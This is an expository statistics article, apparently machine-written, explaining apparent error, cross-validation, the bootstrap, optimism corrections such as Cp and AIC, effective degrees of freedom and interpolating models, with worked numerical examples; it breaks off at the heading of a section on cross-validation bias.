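# Apparent error and resampling error as estimates of a model's prediction error

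## What does it mean to estimate a model's prediction error?

A model's prediction error is the average penalty for its mistakes on cases that were not used to build it. A hospital that has built a model of surgical risk from past patients needs to estimate this error before it relies on the model for new ones. The new patients' outcomes are not yet known, so the estimate has to come from the past data. Statisticians can score the model on the same data they used to fit it, which gives the apparent error, also called training error or resubstitution error. Or they can hold back some of the data, fit the model (or copies of it) to the rest, and score the fits on the data they held back, which gives a resampling error. Cross-validation and the bootstrap are the best-known procedures of this second kind. The two estimates usually differ for the same model, sometimes widely, and statisticians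 have worried about the gap since at least the 1930s.

### Training set, rule and loss

A training set $T$ consists of $n$ observations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x_i$ holds the inputs and $y_i$ the outcome. *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) gives the example of surgery, where the inputs might be a patient's age, weight, sex and disease history, and the outcome whether the patient survived the operation. A learner is a fixed procedure, such as least squares or a decision-tree algorithm, that turns the training set into a prediction rule $\hat f_T$, a function that returns a prediction for any new $x$. The procedure covers every step that depends on the data, including the choice of which inputs to keep.

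The loss $L(y,\hat y)$ scores a prediction $\hat y$ against the true outcome $y$. For a numerical outcome, the usual loss is squared error, $(y-\hat y)^2$. For a categorical outcome, it is usually 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average loss is the proportion of wrong predictions.

Standard theory assumes that the training observations and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. Whether this holds depends on what will be new when the model is used. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. For a claim about people outside the study, the data hold only 30 independent cases. If recordings from the same person correlate at 0.6, the 600 recordings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

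### Three different errors

The phrase "prediction error" covers three quantities, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from leaving open which one is meant. The conditional error belongs to the one model in hand:

$$\mathrm{Err}_T = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y_0,\hat f_T(x_0)) \mid T\big].$$

A model's prediction error is the average loss its rule would have on an infinitely large test set. The training set and the rule are fixed, and only the new case $(x_0,y_0)$ is random.

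The expected error averages the conditional error over all training sets of size $n$ from the same population:

$$\mathrm{Err} = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathrm{Err}_T\big].$$

The expected error describes a learner at a given sample size, not a particular model. Plotting it against $n$ gives the learning curve. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, point out that a practitioner deploying a specific model cares most about the conditional error, while a researcher comparing fitting algorithms may want the expected error. A cross-validation estimate from the practitioner's own data tracks the conditional error only weakly.

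The in-sample error keeps the training inputs and draws fresh outcomes for them:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y_i',\hat f_T(x_i)) \mid T\big],$$

where $Y_i'$ is a new outcome at the old input $x_i$. This suits an experiment in which the investigator sets the doses and will use the same doses again. It suits surgical patients less well, since the next patient will have a new combination of age, weight and history. Classical criteria for choosing among regression models, such as Mallows' $C_p$ and AIC, estimate an error of this sort. Definitions vary a little. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, hold the fitted rule fixed, as in the formula above, whereas Bates and colleagues average over the training outcomes as well and fix only the inputs. Efron and Tibshirani use the name extra-sample error for the case where the new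 inputs come from the population afresh.

As an example, suppose there are no inputs and the rule predicts every future value by the average of the training values. *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) uses this case to introduce cross-validation. Let the population have mean 6 and variance 12, and let the training set be 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the rule predicts 5. Its conditional error under squared loss is the population variance plus the squared distance of the prediction from the population mean, $12+(5-6)^2=13$. The conditional error varies with the training set, and its average over all training sets of four values is the expected error, $12(1+\tfrac14)=15$. Because there are no inputs to hold fixed, the rule's in-sample error equals its conditional error. Someone who has only the four numbers cannot calculate any of these errors,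 because the population mean and variance are unknown.

### The estimators

The apparent error is the easiest estimate to compute. Fit the rule to all $n$ observations, score it on the same $n$, and average:

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i,\hat f_T(x_i)).$$

For the four numbers, the losses are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the apparent error is 5. Apparent error tends to be too low because the rule is tested on the same data used to build it.

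A hold-out splits the data once at random, fits the rule to one part, and averages the loss over the other. In a small sample, the estimate can depend almost entirely on the split. With the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, fitting to 2 and 4 gives the prediction 3, losses of 9 and 25 on the other two numbers, and an estimate of 17. Fitting to 2 and 8 gives the prediction 5 and an estimate of 1.

Cross-validation averages several hold-outs. Arlot and Celisse (2018), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, define the whole family this way, as the mean of hold-out estimates over some list of splits, so that its members differ only in how the list comes about. K-fold cross-validation starts by shuffling the data and cutting them into $K$ parts of roughly equal size. For each part in turn, fit the rule to the other $K-1$ parts and record its loss on every observation in the part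 left out. After $K$ fits each observation has exactly one loss, from a rule that never used it, and the estimate is their average:

$$\mathrm{CV}_K = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i,\hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i)\big),$$

where $k(i)$ is the part that contains observation $i$ and $\hat f^{(-k)}$ is the rule fitted without part $k$.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case $K=n$. It deletes each observation in turn, refits the model to the rest, and predicts the deleted outcome. With the four numbers, the refitted averages are 6, 5.33, 4.67 and 4, the losses are 16, 1.78, 1.78 and 16, and the estimate is the mean loss, 8.89. There is only one way to leave out each observation once, so two analysts with the same data get the same estimate.

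For smaller $K$, the estimate depends on how the data are partitioned. Two-fold cross-validation of the four numbers gives 17 if the parts are {2, 4} and {6, 8}, 8 if they are {2, 6} and {4, 8}, and 5 if they are {2, 8} and {4, 6}. Repeated cross-validation reduces this dependence by running the $K$-fold procedure many times, with a new random partition each time, and averaging the results. This example has only three possible partitions, and their estimates average 10. Analysts can repeat a hold-out in the same way, a procedure often called Monte Carlo cross-validation. Using every possible split (leave-$p$-out) would remove the randomness, but leaving out every possible set of 10 observations from 100 would take about 17 trillion fits.

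The bootstrap instead creates each training set by drawing $n$ observations with replacement from the original $n$, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given observation is missing from a bootstrap sample is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 36.8% unless $n$ is very small, so a sample contains about 63.2% of the distinct observations on average. We fit the rule to each of $B$ bootstrap samples and compute its loss on the observations missing from that sample. The leave-one-out bootstrap estimate averages each observation's loss over the fits that lacked it, then averages over the observations. Efron and Tibshirani found $B=50$ sufficient in their simulations. In the toy problem, the bootstrap sample 2, 2, 6, 8 gives a prediction of 4.5 and a loss of 0.25 on the missing observation, 4. The estimate over all possible bootstrap samples is 10.

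### How the methods arose

The practice of splitting data is older than its theory. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces it to Larson, who in 1931 randomly divided an educational data set, built a regression on one part and tried it on the other to measure how far the correlation between prediction and outcome shrank. In 1941 Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage, and its size depended strongly on how the predictor had been built. Leaving out one case at a time came from discriminant analysis, which assigns cases to groups using measurements. The obvious check on a rule there was to apply it to its own training cases and count the mistakes. Hills in 1966 and Lachenbruch and Mickey in 1968 left out each case in turn instead. Mosteller and Tukey, who remarked that the procedure "squeezes the data almost dry", gave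 the first clear general description of it, also in 1968.

Stone extended the idea from assessing a predictor to choosing one, and he saw that assessing a predictor chosen by leaving cases out requires a second layer of omission. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence". Geisser reached the same method independently. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he argued that statisticians should spend less effort on unobservable parameters and more on predictions, which a client can check by withholding a random part of the data. His scheme allows several observations to be left out at a time, and Arlot and Celisse credit him with K-fold cross-validation as a substitute for leave-one-out that requires less computation. In 1983, Efron defined the optimism of a rule as its true error minus its apparent error. He treated cross-validation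 and the bootstrap as two ways of estimating the average optimism, and compared them in simulations with training sets of only 14 or 20 cases.

### The error of an error estimate

An estimate of prediction error is a number computed from random data, so it is itself random. Another sample from the same population would have given another figure, and where the procedure involves a random split, so would another shuffle of the same sample. Write $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}$ for the estimate and take the expected error as the target. Its bias and variance are

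$$\mathrm{Bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}\big]-\mathrm{Err}, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}-\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}]\big)^2\Big],$$

with both averages running over training sets and splits. An estimate that is too low on average has an optimistic bias, and one that is too high on average has a pessimistic bias. (When people report accuracy instead of error, the signs swap.) The root mean squared error, or RMSE, combines the two into a typical distance from the target:

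$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Bias}^2+\mathrm{Var}}.$$

A biased estimate can have a lower RMSE than an unbiased one. An unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.10 has an RMSE of 0.10, while one that is 0.05 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, has an RMSE of about 0.064.

The sum under the root has only two terms because the expected error is a fixed number. Efron measured his estimators against the conditional error, which changes with the training set, and then the accounting is longer:

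$$\mathbb{E}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}-\mathrm{Err}_T\big)^2 = \mathrm{Bias}^2+\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}})+\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Err}_T)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}},\mathrm{Err}_T).$$

The covariance matters because, other things equal, an estimate that rises and falls with the conditional error from one training set to the next is more accurate than one that moves in the opposite direction.

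The variance has two sources. Sampling variance comes from which observations happened to be drawn from the population, and split noise comes from how the analyst's random numbers divided them. The two-fold estimates of 17, 8 and 5 above differ only because of split noise, and have a standard deviation of about 5 around their mean of 10. Averaging over all the partitions removes split noise but not sampling variance. The four observations, 2, 4, 6 and 8, happen to lie closer together than is typical of a population with variance 12, and reshuffling them would not reveal this. Their closeness is one reason why the apparent error (5), leave-one-out (8.89), fully repeated two-fold cross-validation (10) and the bootstrap (10) all fall below the true values of 13 and 15.

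These properties of the estimator are easy to mix up with the bias and variance of the learner, which appear in a better-known formula. For squared error at an input $x_0$, the expected loss is the noise variance, plus the squared gap between the average prediction and the true mean outcome, plus the variance of the prediction from one training set to another:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_0-\hat f_T(x_0))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x_0) + \big(\mathbb{E}_T[\hat f_T(x_0)]-f(x_0)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_T\big(\hat f_T(x_0)\big),$$

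where $f(x_0)$ is the true mean outcome at $x_0$. This describes how good the predictions are. How well anyone can measure their quality is a separate matter.

A learner that ignores its training data and always returns the same rule has zero variance. If that rule errs on 12% of cases, an estimate of its error rate from 18 test cases still has a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, and about one such test set in ten would show no mistakes. Conversely, even if a learner's rule changes completely with every new training set, the conditional error of any one rule can be measured almost exactly on 100,000 fresh cases.

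Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed data set of 120 cases, from which a 15% hold-out takes 18. Over 20 random splits, the accuracy was 77.8% twice, 83.3% five times, 88.9% eight times and 94.4% five times. With only 18 test cases, each mistake lowers the accuracy by 5.6 points. Repeated five-fold cross-validation of the same cases, with the classes balanced across folds, had nearly the same mean (88.3%, against 87.8% for the hold-out splits) and a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 5.3. The smaller spread shows that the estimate depends less on the partition, but not that it is closer to the true accuracy, since every repetition used the same 120 cases.

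### A regression problem with known answers

Least-squares regression is simple enough for exact calculation, which makes it a good testing ground for these estimators. Bates and colleagues simulate a version with $n=100$ observations and $p=20$ inputs, all independent standard normal variables. The outcome is

$$y_i = x_i^{\top}\theta+\varepsilon_i,$$

with no intercept and with normal noise $\varepsilon_i$ that is independent of the inputs. Set the noise variance to 1. The learner is ordinary least squares, $\hat\theta=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, where $X$ is the $100\times20$ matrix of inputs, and the loss is squared error.

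No rule can have an expected loss below 1 in this problem, because even the true coefficients $\theta$ don't predict the noise. The conditional error of a fitted rule is $1+\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2$, the noise variance plus the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. The estimation error $\hat\theta-\theta$ and the residuals depend only on the inputs and the noise, so a simulation can set all twenty true coefficients to zero without changing any of the errors.

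With 100 observations, the procedures differ as follows in what they fit and what they score.

| Estimator | Model fits | Data behind each fit | Data that score each fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 1 | 100 | the same 100 |
| Hold-out, 80/20 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 10-fold, repeated 20 times | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap, $B=50$ | 50 | 100 draws, about 63 distinct | about 37 |

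For least squares, an algebraic shortcut gives all hundred held-out errors of leave-one-out from a single fit to the full data.

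## Why is the error on the training data too low, and by how much?

When a learner picks the rule with the smallest training loss, a short argument shows which way its apparent error is biased, whatever the loss function. Among all the rules the learner could have picked, let $f^*$ be the one with the lowest error on new data. This rule does not depend on the training set, so its loss there is right on average. The fitted rule has an apparent error no higher than that of $f^*$, because the learner minimized that quantity. Its error on new data is no lower, because no available rule beats $f^*$. Averaging over training sets gives

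$$\mathbb{E}[\overline{\mathrm{err}}] \;\le\; \mathrm{Err}(f^*) \;\le\; \mathrm{Err}.$$

In the regression problem with 100 observations and 20 inputs, $f^*$ uses the true coefficients, and its error is the noise variance, 1. Least squares therefore has an expected apparent error of at most 1 and an expected error of at least 1. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) states this inequality for loss-minimizing procedures in general. The inequality gives the sign of the bias but not its size.

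### The optimism formula

For squared error, the size follows from a few lines of algebra. Hold the training inputs fixed. Let $\mu_i$ be the true mean outcome at $x_i$, so that $y_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\hat y_i$ for the fitted value $\hat f_T(x_i)$. Expanding the expected training loss around $\mu_i$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\hat y_i-\mu_i)^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i(\hat y_i-\mu_i)\big].$$

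Since $\mu_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero, the last expectation equals $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$. This covariance is usually positive because the learner used $y_i$ to compute $\hat y_i$.

Now take a fresh outcome $Y_i'=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i'$ at the same input. The new noise is independent of the training data, and hence of $\hat y_i$, so the cross term vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y_i'-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\hat y_i-\mu_i)^2.$$

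Subtracting and averaging over the $n$ cases leaves the expected in-sample optimism, which statisticians usually write as $\omega$:

$$\omega=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{in}}]-\mathbb{E}[\overline{\mathrm{err}}]=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

The bias is larger the more each outcome influences its own prediction. Suppose one patient's outcome had been higher. If the model's prediction for that patient would have stayed the same, the patient adds nothing to the bias. If the prediction would have risen by as much as the outcome, the patient adds the most that is possible when a prediction moves no more than its outcome.

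Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, stress that the identity needs no assumption about the fitting procedure. The model can be wrong and the noise need not be normal. But the identity is for new outcomes at the training inputs, and it gives the average optimism over training outcomes, not the optimism of one particular fit.

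In the toy problem with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, the rule predicts the average, in which each outcome has weight ¼. Each covariance is therefore $12/4=3$, so the expected optimism is 6 and the expected apparent error is 9. The gap for these four numbers was 8, compared with the expected 6.

### The regression example

Least squares turns the outcomes into fitted values by a matrix multiplication, $\hat y=Hy$ with $H=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$, or leverage, is the amount by which the fitted value for case $i$ rises when its own outcome rises by one unit. The covariance is therefore $\sigma^2h_{ii}$. The leverages sum to the trace of $H$, which is $p$, the number of coefficients, so

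$$\omega=\frac{2\sigma^2p}{n}=\frac{2\times1\times20}{100}=0.40.$$

The expected apparent error is $\sigma^2(1-p/n)=0.80$ and the expected in-sample error is $\sigma^2(1+p/n)=1.20$, so each differs from the noise variance of 1 by 0.20. With 20 free coefficients, the model fits 20% of the noise in the 100 training outcomes, which lowers the apparent error by 0.20. That fitted noise adds error to the predictions for fresh outcomes, which raises the in-sample error by 0.20.

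New cases usually bring new inputs as well, and then the error is higher still. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split the optimism at new inputs into the in-sample optimism, an excess bias and an excess variance. When the true relationship is linear, the excess bias of least squares is zero. When the inputs are also normal, the excess variance is

$$V^+=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}\cdot\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}=0.20\times\frac{21}{79}=0.053.$$

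The expected error at new inputs is thus $1.20+0.053=1.253$, and the total optimism is 0.453. A direct calculation gives the same result. For given training inputs, the prediction at a new point $x_0$ has variance $\sigma^2x_0^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_0$. This variance averages $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)=20/79$ over new points and training sets, compared with exactly $20/100$ over the training points.

The extra 0.053 arises because the training inputs determine where the fit is good. In a sample of 100, the inputs will happen to vary little in some directions, and the data fix the slope there poorly. Few training points lie far out in those directions, so the poor slope does little damage in sample. New points do fall there. Correlation between the inputs makes no difference to the normal-theory figure, but the number of inputs makes a large one:

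| Inputs ($n=100$, $\sigma^2=1$) | Expected apparent error | Expected in-sample error | Expected error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.21 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 24.75 |

With five inputs, the in-sample error and the error at new inputs are nearly equal. With 80 inputs, the in-sample error is about a third of the error at new inputs, and the apparent error is 1/26 of it.

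These figures depend on the inputs being normal, or nearly so. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 observations and 50 inputs, the formula for the excess variance was extremely accurate for normal inputs and very accurate for uniform ones, but it was quite a bit too low for heavy-tailed inputs. When the true relationship was curved, the excess bias exceeded the in-sample bias. Rosset and Tibshirani also prove that neither excess can be negative for least squares, so its average prediction error is never lower at new inputs than at the old ones. But ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero, can have a lower error at new inputs than in sample when the shrinkage is heavy.

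### Counting mistakes

For a yes-or-no outcome coded 1 or 0, and a prediction that is also 1 or 0, the squared error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Counting mistakes is therefore a case of squared error, and the covariance formula carries over. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, proved it as part of a more general theorem about binary data. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that $y_i=1$, the formula becomes

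$$\omega=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\Big[P(\hat y_i=1\mid y_i=1)-P(\hat y_i=1\mid y_i=0)\Big].$$

The bracket is how much more likely the rule is to predict 1 for a case when that case's own outcome was 1 than when it was 0. If every outcome has probability 0.5 of being 1 and the bracket is 0.2 for every case, the optimism is $2\times0.25\times0.2=0.10$, or ten percentage points.

Efron's example uses a professional football player's 100 field goal attempts from the 1969 to 1972 seasons, with distances grouped into five categories between 12 and 55 yards. Efron fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability of success as a smooth function of distance with two parameters, and predicted success whenever the fitted probability exceeded one half. This rule misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks, an apparent error of 0.310. Efron's approximation to the formula put the downward bias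 at only 0.012. He then fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, drawn at random. It misclassified 8 of the 20, an apparent error of 0.400, and the estimated bias rose to 0.066.

Efron attributes the small bias in the full data to having 100 data points for two parameters. With a fifth of the data, the bias was about five and a half times as large. As a check, he used a form of bootstrap, simulating new outcomes from the fitted model and refitting it each time. This gave estimates of the bias of 0.012 for the full data and 0.059 for the subset.

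Adding the bias back gives corrected error rates of 0.322 and 0.466. An error rate measured on 100 kicks has a standard error of about 0.046 from sampling alone, roughly four times the correction. On 20 kicks, the standard error is about 0.11, and the correction is more than half of that. So for a two-parameter model on 100 cases, the optimism is a minor part of the uncertainty.

For least squares, the number of parameters fixes the optimism, but the optimism of an error rate also depends on how many cases have a fitted probability near the cutoff of one half. Only in those cases can an outcome flip its own prediction. Langaas (2023) states in *L3-4*, a set of lecture notes on model assessment, that the covariance formula holds for 0–1 loss but the shortcut $2\sigma^2p/n$ generally does not.

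### Corrections that need no refitting

If the expected optimism is known, or easy to estimate, an analyst can add it to the apparent error and have an estimate of prediction error from a single fit. For least squares this gives Mallows's $C_p$, which dates from 1973:

$$C_p=\overline{\mathrm{err}}+\frac{2p}{n}\hat\sigma^2.$$

In the regression example, with the noise variance known, the correction adds 0.40 to an apparent error that averages 0.80 and so gives 1.20 on average. Akaike's criterion, usually written AIC, does the same job for models fitted by maximum likelihood, with the log-likelihood in place of squared error:

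$$\mathrm{AIC}=-\frac2n\,\mathrm{loglik}+\frac{2p}{n}.$$

For a linear model with normal noise of known variance, the two criteria rank models identically. Efron showed that his theorem also gives Akaike's penalty for logistic regression when the loss is the deviance, which is minus twice the log-likelihood. The expected optimism is then approximately $2p/n$.

Because both criteria aim at the in-sample error, they fall short when the inputs are new. In the example the shortfall is only 0.053, but at 80 inputs $C_p$ would average 1.80 where the error on new cases is 5.21. Rosset and Tibshirani propose adding the excess variance to $C_p$. When the noise variance is unknown and the fitted model itself supplies the estimate, their criterion reduces to

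$$\frac{\mathrm{RSS}\,(n-1)}{(n-p)(n-p-1)},$$

where RSS is the sum of squared training residuals. With an average RSS of 80 in the example, this gives $99/79=1.253$, as it should. The formula coincides with one that Tukey and others had studied in the 1960s.

Generalized cross-validation, which Efron considers nearly a member of the $C_p$ family, requires no refitting, despite its name. The exact leave-one-out shortcut for least squares divides each training residual by $1-h_{ii}$, where $h_{ii}$ is the leverage, before squaring. Generalized cross-validation replaces every leverage with the average, $p/n$, which amounts to dividing the apparent error by $(1-p/n)^2$. In the example, this gives $0.80/0.64=1.25$.

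All such corrections are sensitive to how the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is estimated. For $C_p$, analysts usually estimate it from a larger model thought to have little bias. If they instead use the small model under test, and that model omits a real effect, the estimate is too large and $C_p$ tends to overstate the error. Having to estimate $\sigma^2$ also adds variance. By Rosset and Tibshirani's approximation, it multiplies the variance of their criterion by $1/(1-p/n)^4$, which is about 2.4 in the example and 16 when there are half as many inputs as observations.

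When the model is wrong, $C_p$ is still an unbiased estimate of the in-sample error if $\sigma^2$ is known, because the covariance formula doesn't depend on the true form of the relationship. But the error at new inputs also includes the excess bias, which can't be read directly from the training residuals of a single fit. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations, the version of their criterion with known $\sigma^2$ and no allowance for bias did very well when the true mean was linear and very poorly when it was not. AIC's derivation is a large-sample approximation and assumes that the family of models contains the truth.

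Even when all the assumptions hold, the correction estimates the average optimism and does not track the optimism of the particular fitted model. In Efron's sampling experiment with logistic regression on 20 cases, the correction and the actual optimism had a correlation of −0.84, so the correction tended to be largest for the data sets where the actual optimism was smallest.

### Effective degrees of freedom

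The parameter count $p$ appears in these formulas only because, for least squares, the covariances happen to add up to $\sigma^2p$. For other learners statisticians turn the relation around and define the effective degrees of freedom as

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\omega=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{df}.$$

A learner with 12 degrees of freedom has the same in-sample optimism as least squares on 12 inputs, however many adjustable parameters it has. Patil and colleagues build on this interpretation.

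Many learners compute each fitted value as a weighted sum of the outcomes, $\hat y=Sy$, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Their degrees of freedom are the trace of $S$, which is the sum of each outcome's weight in its own prediction. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, work through several cases. If each prediction is the average outcome of the $k$ nearest training cases, including the case itself, then each outcome has a weight of $1/k$ in its own prediction, and the method has $n/k$ degrees of freedom. With 100 observations and $k=5$, that is 20, the same as least squares on 20 inputs, although the method does not estimate 20 parameters.

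Ridge regression uses fewer degrees of freedom than it has coefficients. It uses $\sum_jd_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinkage and the $d_j$ are the singular values of $X$. These measure how far the inputs spread in each direction. Suppose that the 20 inputs of the example were uncorrelated in the sample and every $d_j^2$ were 100. With $\lambda=100$, each term would be $1/2$, so the model would have 20 nonzero coefficients but 10 degrees of freedom, and its optimism would be 0.20 instead of 0.40.

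### The cost of searching

Analysts often try many inputs and keep the ones that fit best. If they keep three, $p=3$ is too small a value for the $C_p$ formula, because the outcomes have influenced the predictions twice, through the choice of variables and through the estimated coefficients. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, measured the effect of this selection by simulation. He fixed 20 observations on 10 correlated inputs, drew the outcomes 100 times, ran best-subset selection on each draw and computed the covariances directly. When the procedure kept a little under three variables on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom.

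He gives an exact formula for inputs that are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated and scaled to unit length. The starkest case has 100 observations, 100 inputs and no signal, with noise variance 1. Without loss of generality, each input can belong to a single observation. Best-subset selection, at a suitable penalty, then predicts an outcome exactly if it is more than 1 away from zero, and predicts zero otherwise. On average it keeps 31.7 variables, and the search adds another 48 degrees of freedom, for a total of about 80.

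The kept outcomes have no training loss and the rest are small, so the expected apparent error is only 0.20. Correcting for just the 31.7 surviving variables adds 0.63 and gives 0.83. An analyst who did this would conclude that a worthless model was useful, although no rule can achieve an expected error below the noise variance of 1. The correct adjustment uses 80 degrees of freedom, which adds 1.60 and gives 1.80, nearly twice the error of predicting zero every time.

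The search adds more degrees of freedom when many candidate models fit about equally well. Tibshirani also considers 10 strong inputs, with coefficients eight times the noise standard deviation, among 90 useless ones. A procedure that keeps 10 variables picks the right 10 nearly every time, and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. If it keeps five on average, many subsets of the 10 fit about equally well, and the search adds over 30 degrees of freedom.

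The lasso is an exception to the rule that selecting variables adds degrees of freedom beyond the number kept. For a penalty fixed in advance and normal noise, its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of variables it keeps, because it also shrinks their coefficients toward zero, which exactly offsets the effect of the search. If the analyst then refits the chosen variables by ordinary least squares, the degrees of freedom again exceed the expected number of variables kept.

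A decision tree searches over the inputs and cut points at every split. Wang and colleagues estimated the degrees of freedom of such trees by repeatedly simulating outcomes for 100 observations, refitting the model, and summing the covariances between the outcomes and the fitted values. For a spline with ten coefficients, this method gave 9.99 degrees of freedom. A regression tree with one split has only two leaves, but it used 5.7 degrees of freedom when there was one input to split on and 9.9 when there were ten. A tree with 16 leaves used 29.0 with one input and 48.5 with ten. For the single split on ten inputs and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is about 0.20, whereas using the number of leaves as the degrees of freedom gives 0.04.

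Tuning adds degrees of freedom in the same way. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025), a study of procedures that add one variable at a time, notes that its comparisons hold for fixed settings. If the analyst picks the number of variables by looking at the outcomes, the degrees of freedom must count that choice too. In practice, few analysts could list everything they tried, so a formula that needs the complete list is hard to apply correctly.

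### When the apparent error is zero

The one-nearest-neighbor rule predicts, for any case, the outcome of the closest training case. A training case is its own nearest neighbor, so the apparent error is 0 on any data set without conflicting duplicates. Each outcome has a weight of 1 in its own prediction, and the degrees of freedom are $n$, the highest value that averaging over neighbors can give. Langaas applies the rule to two equally common classes with inputs unrelated to the class, where the apparent error is 0 and the true error is 0.5. In Efron's formula, each $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ is 0.25 and the bracket is 1, so the optimism is also 0.5. If the classes were well separated, the same rule might err on only 2% of new cases, and its apparent error would still be 0.

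Large neural networks can behave the same way. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned every training label, though no network can predict random labels for new pictures better than chance. With the true labels, networks of the same design also reached zero training error, but they classified most new pictures correctly.

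Any model that reproduces its training outcomes exactly, called an interpolator, has $\mathrm{df}=n$, so its optimism and its expected in-sample error are both $2\sigma^2$. $C_p$ with $\mathrm{df}=n$ and a correct $\sigma^2$ gives this value, but because the value is the same for every interpolator, it can't help choose among them. Their errors at new inputs can differ enormously. Patil and colleagues point out that, as the sample grows, a good interpolator's error at new inputs can fall to the noise variance while its in-sample error stays at twice that level. Such a model is smooth between the training points and departs from the true function only very close to each noisy outcome.

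They illustrate this with least squares on 100 observations and between 1 and 300 inputs, where the true relationship is nonlinear and additional inputs help to approximate it. With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and they use the one with the smallest norm. The error at new input values shows "double descent": it falls, rises steeply as the number of inputs approaches 100, then falls again. The best model has more than 100 inputs, a range in which the apparent error is always zero and the classical degrees of freedom stay at 100.

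To fix this, they define degrees of freedom by the optimism at new inputs. For least squares on $d$ normal inputs and a correct linear model, this optimism is $\sigma^2\big(\tfrac dn+\tfrac d{n-d-1}\big)$, the quantity that equals 0.453 in the regression example. For any other model, the degrees of freedom are the $d$ at which least squares would have the same optimism. Suppose two interpolators of 100 observations with noise variance 1 have errors of 1.5 and 3 at new inputs. Both have 100 degrees of freedom by the classical definition, but about 50 and 70 by the new one. Patil and colleagues also grew a tree on 2,000 observations until it fitted them perfectly, then averaged more and more such trees. As the number of trees rose, both the new measure and the error at new inputs fell.

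Theoretical results from 2026 do not establish whether a training error of zero is generally desirable. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) studies linear models with at least as many parameters as observations. Depending on prior information about the coefficients, near-optimal prediction in these models can require a training error close to zero or one close to the noise variance. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves that, in certain spaces of smooth functions, an interpolator whose norm is close to the smallest possible has a prediction error that exceeds the best achievable one by at least a constant, however large the sample.

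When a model has zero apparent error, all of its prediction error is optimism, so the estimate has to come entirely from the correction. The new degrees of freedom can't provide that correction from a single fit. To calculate them, Patil and colleagues suggest first estimating the error at new inputs, for instance by cross-validation, and then subtracting the apparent error.

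## Why does cross-validation tend to overstate the error?

Cross-validation scores each observation with a model that wasn't trained on it, which avoids the optimism of the apparent error. But those models are trained on less data than the model the analyst will use, and models trained on less data usually predict worse, so cross-validation tends to overstate the error.

### The bias as a gap on the learning curve

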